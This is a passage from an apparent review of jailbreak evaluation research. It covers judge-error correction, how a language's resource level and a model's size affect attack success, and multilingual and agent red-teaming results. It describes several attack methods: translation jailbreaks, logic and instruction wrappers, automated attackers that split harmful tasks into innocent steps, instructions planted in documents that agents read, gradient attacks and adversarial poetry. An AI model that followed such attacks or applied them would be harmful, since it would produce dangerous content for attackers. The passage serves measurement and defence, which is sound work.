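In practice the tester has to estimate both error rates from responses that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from that step. With n test responses, m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

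[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

The correction works only if TPR is greater than FPR and the judge has the same error rates on the labelled responses as on the test responses. The share of real successes does not have to be the same in the two sets, so a tester can collect more of whichever label is scarce.

The precision of the correction depends heavily on the number of labels. Suppose the tester in the invented example has 400 test responses in each language, plus 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures in each. The corrected difference is 10 points in the right direction, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +25. The correction has removed the false ordering, but because the interval includes zero, it hasn't established the true one. More than half of the variance comes from the 100 labelled failures in the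 low-resource language, so more labels would help most there.

A tester might use a single pair of error rates for both languages to reduce labeling, but this cannot correct a false ordering. Subtracting the same FPR from both ASRs and dividing by the same number widens the gap between them without changing their order. In the example, averaging the two false positive rates gives 0.15. The corrected rates become 9.3% for English and 22.0% for the low-resource language, and the gap grows from 9.5 to 12.7 percentage points.

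Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. The study used exam questions, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw scores from two judges placed it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the scores with error rates shared by both models widened the gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false certainty but widened the intervals to about 100 points or more.

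The intervals were so wide because one of the judges could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. That judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The variance grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)², so with equal numbers of labels, this difference alone gives Gemma's corrected rate about 16 times the variance of Qwen's. Another method, which starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them, got the direction right but overestimated the difference at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends that researchers report the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and make a weaker claim when TPR − FPR is small or differs between models. These checks can miss problems, as they did in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the checks looked fairly good, but the shared correction still produced a false difference.

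A simpler correction is to multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. This requires labels only for the flagged responses. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the correction moved an attack from first place to last. That attack makes small random changes to a request and may try up to 10,000 times, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. But the correction doesn't add back harmful responses that the judge missed, so it could distort a comparison if the judge misses more of them in one condition than in the other.

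Some test developers account for judge error in what they publish. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within set boundaries, has a judge that flags too many violations. Its main result is the uncorrected estimate, with the corrected one given as a sensitivity analysis. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* withholds each system's results by hazard type because its judge's error rate is above target and its developers can't yet calculate a margin of error that includes judge error.

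Without labels, a tester can still work out how large the judge's errors would have to be to explain a result. In the Telugu study by Atil and colleagues, the jailbreak's ASR was 94.5% in English and 60.0% in Telugu. If the English figure is right, the true order could be different only if the judge missed more than a third of the unsafe answers in Telugu. For plain requests, the rates were 6.0% in English and 50.0% in Telugu, so the judge would need to have wrongly flagged nearly half of the Telugu answers that weren't unsafe. Smaller errors in both languages at once could have the same effect. About a hundred human labels for each kind of answer in each language would show whether the judge made errors on that scale.

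## Language resource level: when high-resource languages are the weaker ones

The expectation that models are less safe in low-resource languages comes largely from two sets of tests in 2023, one of GPT-4 by Yong, Menghini and Bach and one of ChatGPT by Deng and colleagues. Later tests with plain requests mostly found the same pattern, at least for open models, which anyone can download and run. With jailbreaks, some tests found models less safe in low-resource languages, while others found them less safe in high-resource ones.

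### Where the expected gradient still holds

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three open models on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by the amount of training data. With translation alone, Llama-3.1-8B's average ASR rose from about 8% in the top tier, which includes English, Spanish and Chinese, to over 70% in the two lowest tiers. Its ASR reached 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. In the lowest tier, the averages were close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 35% for Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model.

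Refusals fell sharply between the second and third language tiers. Ifebi and colleagues also altered the requests, for example by translating only the harmful words, and recorded whether the model mostly refused for each combination of language and alteration. Llama mostly refused in 80% of combinations in the first tier and 75% in the second, but only 31% in the third, which contains Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. The other two models changed at the same point. One alteration, writing the translated request in a different script, did not follow the gradient. It succeeded 97% of the time in Chinese on Llama, but never in Yoruba on Aya or Qwen.

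The success rates are probably too high, because any answer that wasn't a refusal counted as a success. A filter removed garbled text, very short replies and replies in the wrong language, but a fluent answer to a misunderstood request would still have counted. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, translated requests had a 96.0% success rate under similar scoring but only 2.7% under a stricter judge.

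Other tests of Llama-3.1-8B found a gap in the same direction but of a different size. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe responses to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe responses to 375 requests in five other languages, or 9.3%. The rate in Swahili was 10.7%, whereas Atil and colleagues measured 45.0% on the same model with different requests and a different judge.

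Researchers have also looked for the gradient inside models. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. A model represents each prompt internally as a vector, a long list of numbers. The researchers took the average vector for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. This gave a direction, r_en, that earlier work had linked to refusal. The same subtraction in another language gives r_L, and the share of the English refusal signal that survives in that language is

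retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

where the dot stands for the dot product of two vectors. The share would be 100% if harmful prompts in Hausa moved the model as far in the refusal direction as harmful prompts in English do. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and language it was below 10%, and in six it was negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

A weak refusal signal could explain why a model doesn't refuse, but Oppong and colleagues did not examine responses, so their results don't show how often the models gave harmful answers. A model that can't read Twi would also show little movement towards refusal. The researchers argue that the models understand the prompts, because literal translations and culturally adapted versions had nearly identical directions. However, they calculated both directions by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts, which makes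 the two look more alike. A model might also represent two Twi sentences similarly without understanding either.

Ifebi and colleagues have better evidence on this point. In third-tier languages such as Hindi, a simple classifier could usually identify harmful requests from the model's internal activity, even when the model complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the later layers. The models therefore seem to detect harmful requests in Hindi even when they comply with them, but may not detect them in Yoruba at all.

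*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that attack success rose for most models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, by 23 percentage points in Yoruba for GPT-4o mini. But most models understood little Yoruba, which lowered attack success rates without making the models safer. Aya 101, whose training included African languages, had the highest attack success rate in English, at 60%. Its comprehension rate in Yoruba was only 28%, so its true attack success rate there should be at most 28%, less than half its rate in English.

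*TukaBench* deals with this problem by counting deflections separately from refusals and successful jailbreaks. Models refused less often in seven African languages than in English, and least often when the prompts were adapted to African settings, but a response that wasn't a refusal could be a deflection rather than a successful jailbreak. Human checks showed that automated judges were less reliable in the lower-resource languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which let human ratings override the automated judge, found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the gap varied with the type of harm.

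### English and Telugu in six models

Atil and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of plain and jailbroken requests. They tested four high-resource languages (English, Spanish, German and Chinese), three medium-resource (Arabic, Turkish and Korean) and three low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). They used the 200 HarmBench requests and 520 from AdvBench, another public set. The logic jailbreak restates a request in formal logic, and the instruction jailbreak surrounds it with instructions that discourage refusal.

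When the researchers ranked the languages across all six models, English was the safest on plain requests and the least safe under the logic jailbreak. Telugu was the third least safe on plain requests and the safest under both jailbreaks. These rankings hide large differences between models, as the percentages of unsafe answers on HarmBench show:

| Model | Plain, English | Plain, Telugu | Logic, English | Logic, Telugu | Instruction, English | Instruction, Telugu |
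|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 47.5 | 80.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 35.5 | 59.5 | 27.5 | 99.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 50.0 | 74.0 | 40.0 | 94.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 49.5 | 66.5 | 27.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 4.0 | 61.0 | 54.5 | 15.0 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |

On plain requests, only the four open models show the expected gradient. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to between 3.0% and 8.0% of requests in each of the ten languages, and Sonnet 4's highest rate was 6.0%, in both English and Swahili. Llama-3.1-70B gave unsafe answers to 13.5% of requests in English and 4.0% in Spanish, although the paper describes English as the safest language for the open models.

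The logic jailbreak succeeded more often in English than in Telugu on all four open models, by 32 to 61 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap of 6.5 points could be due to chance with 200 requests per language, and Sonnet 4 showed no difference. The result for Qwen2.5-7B depends on the requests. In Telugu, the jailbreak succeeded on 19.0% of HarmBench requests but 77.7% of AdvBench requests, compared with 63.5% of AdvBench requests in English. Atil and colleagues also found that replacing words in the logical formulas with synonyms often changed the success rate substantially, so a single figure for one model and language may depend heavily on the wording of the translation.

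The instruction jailbreak succeeded more often in English than in Telugu on both Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B, and less often on Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4. The direction was the same for every model on AdvBench. Resource level does not explain these results well. Bengali and Telugu are both low-resource languages, but averaged over the six models on HarmBench, Bengali had the highest success rate of all ten languages, at 71%, and Telugu the lowest, at 54%. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 82.0% of requests in Bengali and 15.0% in English.

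The two groups differ in how well the models resisted the jailbreak in English. The three models with a reversal gave unsafe answers in English at least 94.5% of the time, so their rates could hardly rise in another language. The other three resisted at least half of the requests in English. Sonnet 4 usually detected the jailbreak in English and refused, but in Turkish it gave unsafe answers to 44.0% of the requests. Its protection against this jailbreak was evidently strongest in English, as the usual argument predicts for safety training in general.

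Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow unusual prompts better in the languages they know best, and so are easier to jailbreak in them. Their data can't confirm this, because the unsafe rate doesn't separate refusals from invalid responses. Under the instruction jailbreak, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave no unsafe answer to 42% of Telugu requests, but it may have refused them or replied incoherently. Native speakers checked samples of the judge's labels in nine of the languages, with reasonable agreement, but the researchers had not yet found a Swahili speaker.

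Wang and colleagues' finding that small English-only models were easier to attack in high-resource languages is stronger evidence for incapacity as a cause. These models were never trained to use low-resource languages, so it is more plausible that they couldn't follow the requests than that they had learned to refuse them.

### Reversals in languages that models understand

Most large models handle both English and Spanish well, so poor comprehension cannot easily explain a difference between them. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) compared US English with Mexican Spanish on 363 jailbreak scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Two native speakers translated the prompts and a third checked them. Nine native speakers of each language then rated the harm in the answers on a five-point scale, and any rating above the lowest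 counted as a successful attack.

The overall ASR was 27.8% in English and 22.6% in Spanish, but the four models differed:

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |

Pixtral was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. The effect of language also varied by type of attack. The odds of success in Spanish were 0.45 times those in English for role-play attacks and 1.58 times those in English for attacks that used a harmful image.

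Different people rated the two languages, so a stricter English-speaking panel could explain some of the overall gap. But a difference in strictness alone would have moved all four models in the same direction, and Qwen Omni did not follow the others. Atil and colleagues used an automated judge and found a similar pattern. On HarmBench, both of their jailbreaks succeeded less often in Spanish than in English on every model except Sonnet 4, although three of the ten gaps were under 3 points. The pattern was weaker on AdvBench, where Spanish had the lower success rate in seven of 12 comparisons.

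Ford and colleagues attribute their result to safety training that teaches models to recognise manipulative language in English but not in Spanish. That would make manipulation more successful in Spanish, but they found the opposite for text attacks. Competing objectives explain the result more easily, since attacks that rely on a model's readiness to follow instructions should work best in English. The attacks may also have lost some of their force in translation, since experienced red teamers wrote them all in English. Ford and colleagues reply that this should have weakened the image attacks too, but images don't need translating.

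Some models are weaker in English even on plain requests. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the versions that answer without reasoning step by step, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. The researchers read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from models that were least safe in English, and found the same model complying in detail in English where it gave a short refusal in a low-resource language. They cannot explain the mechanism, but suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

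Of the 22 reversals that Zhang and colleagues counted, 16 come from four Grok models at four sampling settings each, and four come from a single DeepSeek model whose overall rate was only about 3%, so the 22 are not independent cases. When each model is counted once, English was the least safe language for six of 16. The least safe language also depended on the requests. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese on the main test set, but eight GPT configurations were least safe in English on a second set.

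The effect of translation also varies among open models from different developers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translation raised the ASR of Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, from 0% to 13.7% on HarmBench, and that the two Apertus models, developed in Switzerland, also became less safe in nearly every language. Llama was most vulnerable in English. Atil and colleagues found the reverse for Llama-3.1-8B with requests from the same source, so a model's family isn't enough to predict whether translation will make it more or less safe.

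### Translation quality

A poor translation can make a model look safer than it is by destroying the meaning of a harmful request, so that the model can't give the harmful answer. It can also make the model look less safe than it is by turning the request into a harmless question, which the model may answer and the judge may still record as a failure. Zhang and colleagues found a likely example of this in the Bengali version of one test set, where a question about starting a car without its key had become a question about warming up a car. The judge marked 57% of the responses as unsafe.

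Native speakers rated 945 translations in that test set and found noticeable problems in 11%. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular requests were for models to handle safely in particular languages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bad translations mainly produce outliers.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, come to a different conclusion. They tested seven commercial models in English and four languages spoken in Africa: Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. With 47 plain requests, every model was safest in English, but only DeepSeek exceeded 10% in any language, and the overall difference in harmful answers between languages was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With 55 jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, English was the least safe language.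 Marx and Dunaiski then asked native speakers to correct the opening prompt and carry on the conversation themselves. The average rates of harmful conversations were:

| Language | Machine translation or original English | Human red-teamers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
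| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

Across all five languages, the average rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor and that better translations reveal the weakness hidden by poor ones. But English also rose by 15.3 points, and its prompts needed no translation. The main reason for the increase is probably that the human red-teamers could adapt to the model's answers, which the automated test did not do. Only Afrikaans rose more than English. The gap between English and isiXhosa grew from 27 points to 30, and the gap for isiZulu grew from 24 to 26.

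The two sets of results also cover different models. People attacked only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok, while the automated averages match a total over all seven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant. Individual skill also mattered, and only one person tested Swahili. One isiZulu speaker succeeded in 29% of conversations and another in 79%, a larger gap than between any two languages in the table.

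Marx and Dunaiski also report a correlation of up to 0.92 between translation quality and jailbreak success. The languages with the poorest translations also had the least text online, so models probably understood them less well. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether poor translation, poor understanding or both reduced jailbreak success. Irrelevant and nonsensical replies were more common in isiXhosa and isiZulu, but either problem would produce such replies. The researchers had limited the effect of bad translations by keeping only prompts that scored more than one standard deviation above average on three automatic measures of quality.

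The reversal may be due more to the choice of attacks. All 55 came from a collection of conversations in which people had jailbroken a model in English. Attacks chosen for their success in English should do less well in other languages, even against a model that is equally vulnerable in every language.

The paper's comparison with earlier work is also misleading. Marx and Dunaiski contrast their low rates on plain requests with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues measured for Swahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023, and infer that safeguards have improved. But Deng and colleagues' average for plain requests across three low-resource languages was 14.92%, so no single language could have exceeded 45%. The 83.49% must come from another condition, most likely the one with an added jailbreak instruction. Safeguards may well have improved, but this comparison greatly exaggerates any improvement.

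### Agents over several turns

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language affects how readily agents help with harmful tasks. An automated attacker split each task into innocent-looking steps and tried up to ten strategies, each with up to ten turns of conversation. The researchers compared English with Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu.

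They measured how soon an attack succeeded as well as whether it did. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy works, given that all earlier ones have failed. For a task i and strategy number s, the model is

hazard = baseline_i(s) × HR

where the baseline is the hazard in English for that task and HR is the hazard ratio for the language. A ratio above 1 means that the agent gives way sooner than in English. Letting each task have its own baseline prevents easy and hard tasks from distorting the comparison.

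For GPT-5.1, none of the six languages differed clearly from English. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, with a 95% confidence interval for Urdu of 1.18 to 2.08. The open model Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi (0.62 to 0.98) and Telugu (0.44 to 0.74). With 18 comparisons, about one would look like a real difference by chance, so the Hindi result is weak, though the Telugu result is much stronger.

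Talokar and colleagues read the conversations and attributed the lower hazards mainly to imperfect tool use. In Hindi and Telugu, Qwen3-Next often called the right tools but didn't get output that achieved the harmful aim. That would make this another reversal caused by incapacity, although the agent understood enough to try. Qwen3-Next's scores on harmless tasks are evidence against this explanation, since they were nearly as high in Telugu (76.2 out of 100) as in English (79.2). Those tasks were single requests, though, so the scores may not show how well the agent performs over many turns.

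Qwen3-Next also played the attacker, but poor Telugu on the attacker's side is unlikely to explain the result, since the same attacker had no clear disadvantage in Telugu against GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Flash. Judge error is also unlikely to explain it, since people checked samples in all seven languages and found that the automated judges were right in at least 98% of the cases they flagged. The overall finding that language made little difference also held when the attacker planned its strategies in the target language instead of English.

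### Predicting the direction

Atil and colleagues' tables allow a rough test of whether a jailbreak's success rate in English predicts whether it does better or worse in Telugu. Six models, two jailbreaks and two sets of requests give 24 comparisons between the two languages. In 16 of them, the jailbreak succeeded more than half the time in English, and it did worse in Telugu in 13 of those. In the other eight, it did better in Telugu in five, worse in two and equally well in one. This pattern arises partly because a high rate has more room to fall than to rise. The comparisons also reuse the same six models, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would be.

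The older expectation, that lower-resource languages are weaker, is the better guess when a model already resists a jailbreak in English. The defence may not carry over to other languages, as with Sonnet 4 in Turkish and GPT-4o in Bengali. If the model hardly resists the jailbreak in English, English is likely to be among the weakest languages, and a language that the model understands poorly will probably look safer.

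On plain requests, open models usually become less safe as the language's resource level falls, until they can't process the language well enough to give a harmful answer. Commercial models have smaller safety gaps between languages, and whether high-resource or low-resource languages are weaker depends on the developer and sometimes on the set of requests. Expecting lower-resource languages to be less safe is therefore a reasonable default for a plain request to a small open model, but a poor default for Grok.

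The origin of the attacks is harder to allow for. The jailbreaks that Atil, Ford, Marx and their colleagues used were all first written in English, and some had already worked in English. Their results show how well English attacks work in other languages. An attacker who writes a jailbreak in Telugu or isiZulu from the start might succeed more often than any of these attacks did.

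## Model size: when larger models are easier to attack

Testing the effect of size means comparing different models, whereas a tester studying language can send a translated request to the same model. The larger model has usually had more training data and more safety work, and it may also be newer. If it is safer, any of these differences could be the reason. This problem affects every study of size and jailbreaks, which attack finished models through prompts. It may take a different form when attackers poison the training data instead.

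### Size, capability and release date

Models with more parameters tend to be more capable and more recent, so people often treat parameter count, capability and release date as one variable. Capability is what a model can do, usually measured with exam-style tests. Release date matters because newer models have often had newer kinds of safety training.

Training can greatly change a model's vulnerability without changing its size. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of MiniCPM-2B, one of which had an extra stage of training on examples of preferred answers. That version's ASR, averaged over plain requests and eleven jailbreaks, was 60.5%, compared with 41.7% for the other. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 after each stage of its training. With up to ten attempts per request, one set of jailbreak templates succeeded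 on 100% of requests after pretraining, 50% after instruction training, 67% after preference training and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

Capability does not reliably predict vulnerability either. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents running on 22 models to break their deployment rules. Models with higher scores on a graduate-level science exam tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in ASR. GPT-4.5 was an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Release date had a similar relationship to vulnerability. Extra reasoning time helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and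 o3-mini hardly at all.

The differences between models also shrank as the number of attempts grew. The organisers collected the best attacks into a test set covering 44 kinds of rule-breaking. With one attempt at each, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of cases. With ten, most models came close to 100%, so a more capable model could not look much safer than the others.

### Inverse scaling

Inverse scaling occurs when models get worse at a task as they grow. Lin and colleagues reported an early case in 2022, in which larger models were more likely to repeat common misconceptions. In 2023, McKenzie and colleagues published a collection of inverse scaling tasks from a public contest. On several of these tasks, performance fell as models grew and then recovered in still larger ones. An inverse trend across the model sizes tested in a study may therefore not hold for larger models.

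Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, found a similar rise and fall in a security test. They placed malicious instructions in material that AI agents read while doing office tasks. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the attack succeeded in 0.1% of cases at 0.6 billion parameters, 41.8% at 4 billion and 18.7% at 14 billion. The smallest model completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks, so it probably couldn't have carried out the attacker's instructions either. Low ability doesn't explain the fall from 4B to 14B, because those models completed similar shares of their ordinary tasks (30.8% and 27.7%). The study's design may account for part of the peak, since the 4B model was the standard target for the attack.

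Size may help models resist attacks mainly by making safety training work better. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested models without safety training from the Pythia family, which share a design and training data. They trained versions with between 7.6 million and 12 billion parameters to classify texts, then tried to make them choose the wrong class with a gradient attack, which uses a model's internal calculations to optimise text added to the input. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of words, size made no difference.

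The pattern was much clearer for Qwen2.5 chat models, which had been through safety training. From 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each larger model resisted the gradient attack better. Howe and colleagues counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack. The smallest model had refused only about 56% of all requests, presumably those easiest for it to refuse, but it was still the least resistant to the attack.

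When Pythia models were trained to resist attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness, although their training used more computing power. At every size, an attacker gained more from doubling the computing power used for attacks than a defender gained from doubling the computing power used for this training. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew.

### The expected direction in twelve models

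Pal's comparison of twelve models supports the usual expectation within the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, on plain requests as well as under jailbreak. Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral did not fit the trend:

| Model | Plain | Jailbreak | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 7.9 |
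| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.6 | 6.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.0 | 10.9 |

The last column uses odds instead of rates. If an attack succeeds with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a success rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds shift from a plain rate p₁ to a jailbreak rate p₂ is

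s = ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)] − ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)]

and e^s is the number by which the jailbreak multiplies the odds.

Which model the jailbreaks seem to affect more depends on how the increase is measured. They added 59.0 percentage points to the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-0.5B and only 10.8 points to that of Qwen2.5-72B, but they multiplied the small model's rate by 6.0 and the large model's by 7.0. Comparing ratios makes the small model look less affected because its starting rate was so high that it couldn't have grown more than 8.5-fold. Odds have no such ceiling, and they rose more for the small model.

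Across all twelve models, s ranged from 1.7 to 2.9. It averaged 2.33 for the six smaller models and 2.00 for the six larger ones, so the jailbreaks shifted the log-odds by a fairly similar amount at every size. Most of the gap between small and large models was already present on plain requests. The log-odds for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-72B differed by 2.0 on plain requests and 2.8 under jailbreak. Similar shifts in log-odds can still produce different increases in harm. For every 100 requests, the jailbreaks produced 59 more successes on the smallest Qwen model and 11 more on the largest.

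It is unclear whether jailbreaks shift small models more. The difference of 0.33 between the two averages has a 95% confidence interval from 0.0 to 0.7, and small judge errors could explain nearly all of it. A plain rate of 1.8% is about seven responses out of 400, so a few false positives would change the odds considerably. Pal calculated that if the judge caught 90% of real successes and wrongly flagged 1% of failures, the corrected difference would be 0.03. Pal assumed those error rates because nobody had measured them on these responses.

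### Judge agreement and serving method

The judge was least reliable on the most vulnerable models. One person rechecked about 80 responses from each model, and Pal measured the judge's agreement with that person using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and its correlation with jailbreak attack success rate was −0.96. Kappa doesn't show whether the judge counted too many successes or too few.

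As a stress test, Pal assumed that the judge had wrongly counted every unclear response as a success, and subtracted these responses from each model's ASR. The adjusted ASR for Qwen2.5 was 39.7% at 0.5B, 38.9% at 7B and 11.2% at 72B. For the Llama models, it was 40.9%, 36.4% and 15.3%. The gradient among the smaller models nearly disappears, but the large models still have a much lower ASR than the small ones.

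That gap coincides with the change from local to hosted serving. Hosted services may add their own filters, and the settings that control random word choice also differed. In the Llama family, the 70B model belongs to an earlier release than the two small ones. Pal did not run the same model both ways, which would have helped separate the effect of size from that of serving.

Phi-3.5-mini had less than half the jailbreak ASR of Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size. This lead shrinks in the stress test but remains, with adjusted ASRs of 16.2% for Phi and 36.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, although Pal concludes that it disappears. Phi's adjusted ASR is also about level with that of the 70B Llama model. Running Phi without random word choice may have contributed to its low ASR. In a small experiment on the models' internal activity, refusals and compliant answers remained easy to tell apart in Phi under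 jailbreak, but became nearly indistinguishable in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The experiment covered only those two models, so it can't show why Phi did better than others of its size.

Mixtral was the other exception, with an ASR more than twice that of Llama-3.1-70B. Mixtral uses only 13 billion parameters at a time, and its ASR is less surprising if we count only those, which would place it between the 7B and 70B models. This design probably doesn't fully explain the result, because DeepSeek-V3 has a similar one and had an ASR of 12.0%. Mixtral was also the oldest model in the study.

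### Reversals in Gemma-3 and GPT-5

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, found the opposite trend in Google's Gemma-3 family. They generated new harmful requests, many based on documented AI incidents, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. The share of unsafe answers was 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The small drop from 12 to 27 billion could be due to chance, but the rise from 1 to 12 billion is much too large for that.

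The researchers read responses from a separate set of tests and found that the 27B model would give an ethical warning and then supply the harmful content. The 1B model refused one of the same requests outright. It answered 96.3% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, so it wasn't refusing everything. Incapacity is therefore a less likely explanation here than for Qwen3-0.6B in the agent test.

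The reversal barely shows on an older leaderboard that averages nine fixed safety tests. The 1B model scored 93.3% there and the 27B model 92.2%, a gap of 1.1 points instead of 8.3. Deniz and colleagues argue that most models now score too close to the maximum for such tests to distinguish them. However, their own method may exaggerate the gap, because they favoured requests on which models disagreed. They also list the 27B model as 85.5% safe in the main results but only 13.5% safe in a comparison of two judges, and they don't explain the discrepancy. That comparison omits the smaller Gemma-3 models, so the second judge's scores can't confirm the reversal.

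Wang and colleagues provide some independent support from small models in the same family. Their average attack success rate was 20.1% for Gemma-3 at 270 million parameters and 38.8% at 1 billion. But the other families that Deniz and colleagues tested did not show the same pattern. Unsafe answers stayed at about 1% in Qwen3.5 from 4 to 122 billion parameters, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss they fell from 2.9% at 20 billion to 0.6% at 120 billion. Llama's 8B model was safer than its 70B model, but the trend did not continue down to 3B and 1B.

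*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) describes a "scale paradox" in which smaller models resist harmful requests in verse better than larger ones. Of 20 poems, none succeeded against GPT-5-nano, one (5%) succeeded against GPT-5-mini and two (10%) succeeded against the full GPT-5. If the smallest and largest models were equally vulnerable, two successes between them would still both fall on the same model about half the time.

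The study's second set, of 1,200 poems, allows a much better test. The table lists each family's models from smaller to larger. Since companies don't publish the sizes of many of these models, the order partly relies on their product names:

| Models | ASR on 20 poems | ASR on 1,200 poems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: nano, mini, full | 0%, 5%, 10% | 1.5%, 3.7%, 6.1% |
| Claude: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 10%, 45%, 35% | 0.6%, 9.7%, 5.5% |
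| Gemini 2.5: Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 75%, 90%, 100% | 64.8%, 65.8%, 66.7% |
| Grok 4: Fast, full | 45%, 35% | 35.6%, 34.4% |
| Qwen3: 32B, Max | 70%, 90% | 69.1%, 55.4% |
| Llama 4: Scout, Maverick | 70%, 70% | 49.6%, 43.4% |
| gpt-oss: 20B, 120B | 65%, 50% | 23.3%, 8.9% |

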